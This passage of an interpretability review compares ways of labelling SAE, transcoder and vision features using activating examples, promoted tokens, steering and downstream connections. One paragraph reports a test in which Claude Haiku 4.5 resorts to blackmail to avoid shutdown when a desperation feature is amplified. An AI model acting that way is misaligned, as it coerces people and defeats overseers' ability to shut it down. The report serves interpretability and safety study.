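| All three, raw | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

On Gemma's residual features, the raw combination of all three sources beat the activation-based label by 10 points on the input test and almost 16 on the output test. After correction for guessing, the judge recognised the steered text for about 47% of features when given the combination, compared with 24% when given the label. Joined descriptions scored slightly higher than the raw combination on the output test, but barely higher than the label on the input test.

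The claim is weaker for Llama's neurons, where no combination came first on either test. The labels that Transluce selected by simulation score did best on the input test, with 89.8%. VocabProj alone did best on the output test, with 45.8%, which is within error of the joined descriptions' 44.6% but clearly above the raw combination's 41.8%.

The raw combination beat each individual source on both tests in only three of the revised paper's seven feature types (the two Gemma types and GPT-2 small's residual features). It scored higher than ordinary activation-based labels on both tests in six types, though three of the six gains on the output test were within the margin of error. In the seventh type, Llama's residual features, it scored less than a point lower on the output test. Someone who now uses activation-based labels would therefore risk little by adding output evidence.

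### What each source adds

Adding activating passages to the two token lists raised the input score by 13 to 43 points, depending on the feature type. It changed the output score by less than 4 points in either direction, and by less than 1 on average, with overlapping confidence intervals in every case. On Gemma's residual features, the two token lists reached 63.0% on the output test without any activating text. The explainer had different instructions when it saw no passages, so the passages weren't the only difference between the conditions. Even so, they seem to add little for someone who only wants to predict the effects of steering.

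Adding passages to an output-based description can lower its score on the output test. On Gemma's residual features, VocabProj scored 56.5% alone but 52.0% when the explainer also saw passages. Adding TokenChange to passages and VocabProj raised the score to 64.9% on these features and by 10 points on Gemma's MLP features. For the other feature types, it added at most 6 points. Adding VocabProj to passages and TokenChange never raised the score by more than about 3 points. TokenChange, which measures a feature's effects, was thus more useful than VocabProj, at least in Gemma, but it also has the advantage of using nearly the same intervention as the test.

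The token lists also improved the input scores, which is harder to explain. On GPT-2 small's MLP features, VocabProj descriptions passed the input test only 6.3% of the time, but adding the same token lists to the passages raised the score from 39.7% for the existing labels to 51.2%. TokenChange, which passed 6.1% of the time alone, raised it to 51.1%. The tokens may have helped the explainer identify what the passages had in common. But two different lists that scored poorly alone produced almost the same gain, so part of it may come from the instructions and longer format that both combinations shared. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the combined descriptions are sensitive to prompt wording. Differences between explainers probably account for little of the gain, since regenerated labels scored nearly the same as the existing ones.

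### Longer descriptions and extra guesses

A longer description has more chances to be right. In the input test, the model that writes the sentences doesn't have to cover every part of the description, and a single activating word is normally enough for an SAE feature to pass. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this is one reason the raw combination does well on the input test.

Length can't be the whole explanation, however. A joined description contains the entire activation-based label, but on Gemma's MLP features it passed the input test only 31.6% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the label alone. The sentence writer probably based some of its five sentences on the output-based parts, or combined the parts in ways that no longer activated the feature.

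In the output test, a description loses nothing for parts that match none of the three sets of text. The scores for Gemma's residual features allow a rough check of how much this could matter. After correction for guessing, the judge recognised 24% of features from the label, 35% from VocabProj and 32% from TokenChange. If these successes were independent and the judge always noticed the part that fitted, at least one part would succeed for

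$$1-(1-0.24)(1-0.35)(1-0.32)\approx 66\%$$

of features. The joined descriptions reached about 50%. Pooling separate guesses could therefore produce the entire gain, even if no description captured how a feature's inputs relate to its effects.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain the joined descriptions' output scores differently, suggesting that concise descriptions are easier to match with steered text. That advantage wouldn't obviously extend to three descriptions joined together, and the paper gives no word counts.

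A better control would give the explainer the feature's own activating passages with another feature's token lists, keeping the instructions and length the same. If those descriptions still beat the ordinary labels on the input test, the gain would come from the format. The control for joined descriptions could combine three labels, each written from a different sample of activating passages. This would allow the same number of guesses without output evidence. The paper reports neither comparison.

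In the paper's human evaluation, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features. They preferred the raw combination to both the activation-based labels and VocabProj, for describing the features' inputs as well as their effects. People can mark a description down for irrelevant additions, so this is some evidence that the combined descriptions are better. But the students might also have rated descriptions higher for covering more.

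### A less encouraging result with transcoders

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested combined descriptions of transcoder features. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of rebuilding one set of activations. Their method, WeightLens, uses the weights to find tokens that should activate a feature, then keeps only those that activate it when the model runs. They compared these token lists with versions that added promoted tokens, using about 250 features per layer of Gemma 2 2B.

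FADE's faithfulness score, which is based on effects on the output, was low for every method, though it rose somewhat in later layers. The researchers think that changing one transcoder feature rarely has a large effect, because other features have similar effects. If so, even a perfect description would score badly, and we can infer little from the result about whether output evidence improves descriptions.

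One of their examples shows why a description may need to cover both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. A feature in layer 21 fires on the word "on" and on certain verbs, but its main effect is to help produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". The researchers found this by letting the model generate 15 more tokens and tracing which of them the feature had influenced. A description of the activating words alone would omit these phrases, and a list of promoted next tokens might show only fragments of them.

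### Evidence from downstream features

The tokens a feature promotes also don't show which features in later layers it acts through. In preliminary work published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) tested whether information about these downstream features helps predict steering effects. They used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and contributes to the output of every later MLP block (Transformer Circuits Thread).

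To rank a feature's downstream connections, they used target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). For a source feature $j$ and a later target feature $i$, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives it as

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[y_i\,x_j]}{\mathbb{E}[y_i]}\,U_{ij}.$$

Here $x_j$ and $y_i$ are the activations of the source and target, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over text, and $U_{ij}$ is the weight of the direct connection between them. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation. Suppose the target is at 1 on 100 tokens and at zero elsewhere, and the source is at 2 on 50 of those tokens. The fraction is then 1, so TWERA equals the connection weight. If the two features are never active together, TWERA is zero, however large the weight. The Transformer Circuits Thread reports many such unused connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Golimblevskaia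 and colleagues note as a limitation that the ranking also depends on the text used to compute it.

For example, two features for "green" were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. They activated on similar examples and promoted mostly "green" tokens. Turning down the first changed the answer to "Red", but turning down the second had no effect. The second feature's downstream connections concerned the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours, which suggested that it would affect answers about those codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, turning this feature down did change the answer, from the code for green to the code for blue.

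For a broader test, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike by the usual evidence. In each group, turning down only one feature changed the model's response to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates by how likely each was to be that feature. If the correct feature came in place $r$ among $n$ candidates, the normalised rank was

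$$\frac{r-1}{n-1},$$

which is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for a random one. The researchers varied the order of the candidates and averaged the results.

| Evidence given to the model | Average normalised rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

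In a group of five, the improvement from 0.446 to 0.355 would move the correct feature from an average place of about 2.8 to 2.4. With ten groups, this gain could easily be luck. If every group counted equally, moving the correct feature from last place to first in one group would change the average by 0.1, more than the improvement of 0.091. Goel and colleagues give no confidence intervals and call the gain modest.

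The researchers chose candidates that were hard to tell apart using activating examples and promoted tokens. The poor results for this evidence therefore don't show that it is generally useless, and the test can't show that downstream features are usually more informative than promoted tokens. It does suggest that downstream features can help when the usual evidence isn't enough.

Goel and colleagues also describe a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Among several features related to desperation, only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of just discussing it. Turning up that feature made the model resort to blackmail, but turning up the others did not.

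### Steering a vision model on a blank image

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, tested combining both kinds of evidence in models that have a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, and a language model that takes those vectors as input. They gave the encoder a plain white image, added one SAE feature's direction at every position, and asked the language model to describe what the image showed. They used its answer as the feature's description.

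They compared this method with descriptions based on the five images that activate the feature most, and with a hybrid that adds the feature's direction while the model views those five images. To score a description, they had an image generator draw pictures from it. The score is the probability that one of these pictures activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so an uninformative description would score about 0.5. The results below are for activating images with heatmaps that mark where the feature fires.

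| Vision encoder and layer | Steering on a blank image | Activating images | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle layer | 0.675 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | 0.773 | 0.857 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3-14B, middle layer | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.833 |

The hybrid did best in all three cases. Description length is less likely to explain its advantage here than in the study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, because the hybrid and the image-based method used the same prompt, which asked for a single sentence. When the researchers steered with random directions on a blank image, the score was 0.439, compared with 0.691 for real features in the same sample. They did not test a hybrid with random directions, which would have tested more directly whether the gain depends on the right feature.

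In Gemma 3's later layer, steering alone outscored the hybrid on another measure, the overlap between the image regions that match a description and those where the feature fires. Steering alone scored 0.204 and the hybrid at most 0.196, although the paper says the hybrid did best on every measure.

Steering can correct some mistakes that come from relying on activating images. For example, if a feature for branches fires mostly on photographs of birds in trees, an explainer may describe the bird. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 Gemma features with the largest differences in overlap score between steering and activating images. With heatmaps, the image-based method described an animal for 125 features where steering described the background. The hybrid method still made the same substitution for 116 features.

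The study's measures all concern when a feature fires or what its activating images contain. The results therefore support using an intervention to describe a feature's inputs better, but they don't show whether the hybrid better predicts the feature's effects on the model's output.

### What a combined label should record

For the business feature that promotes "war", Gur-Arieh and colleagues give a combined description that mentions phrases about bidding and words associated with warfare, "indicating its focus on competitive strategies and conflicts". The first part is useful because it describes the inputs and effects separately. The ending merges them into a vague theme, and a reader who relied on it might expect steering to produce advice on business strategy.

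A more useful label would have three separate entries. The first would describe the inputs as competition and bidding, mainly in business and finance. The second would describe the effects, listing "war" and its equivalents in other languages as promoted tokens and listing any suppressed tokens separately. The third would connect the two by stating that the feature promotes "war" as a description of competition, as in "bidding war". Researchers could then score the first entry with an input test and the second with an output test, so that extra words in one could not raise the score of the other.

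The third entry needs a separate test. If the entry is correct, turning the feature down after "The two supermarkets are locked in a price" should make "war" less likely as the next word. Turning the feature up after a neutral opening might instead produce text about actual warfare. The label should therefore record the prompt and steering strength behind each observed effect. It could also record whether the feature connects mainly to downstream features for commercial rivalry or to those for armies and battles.
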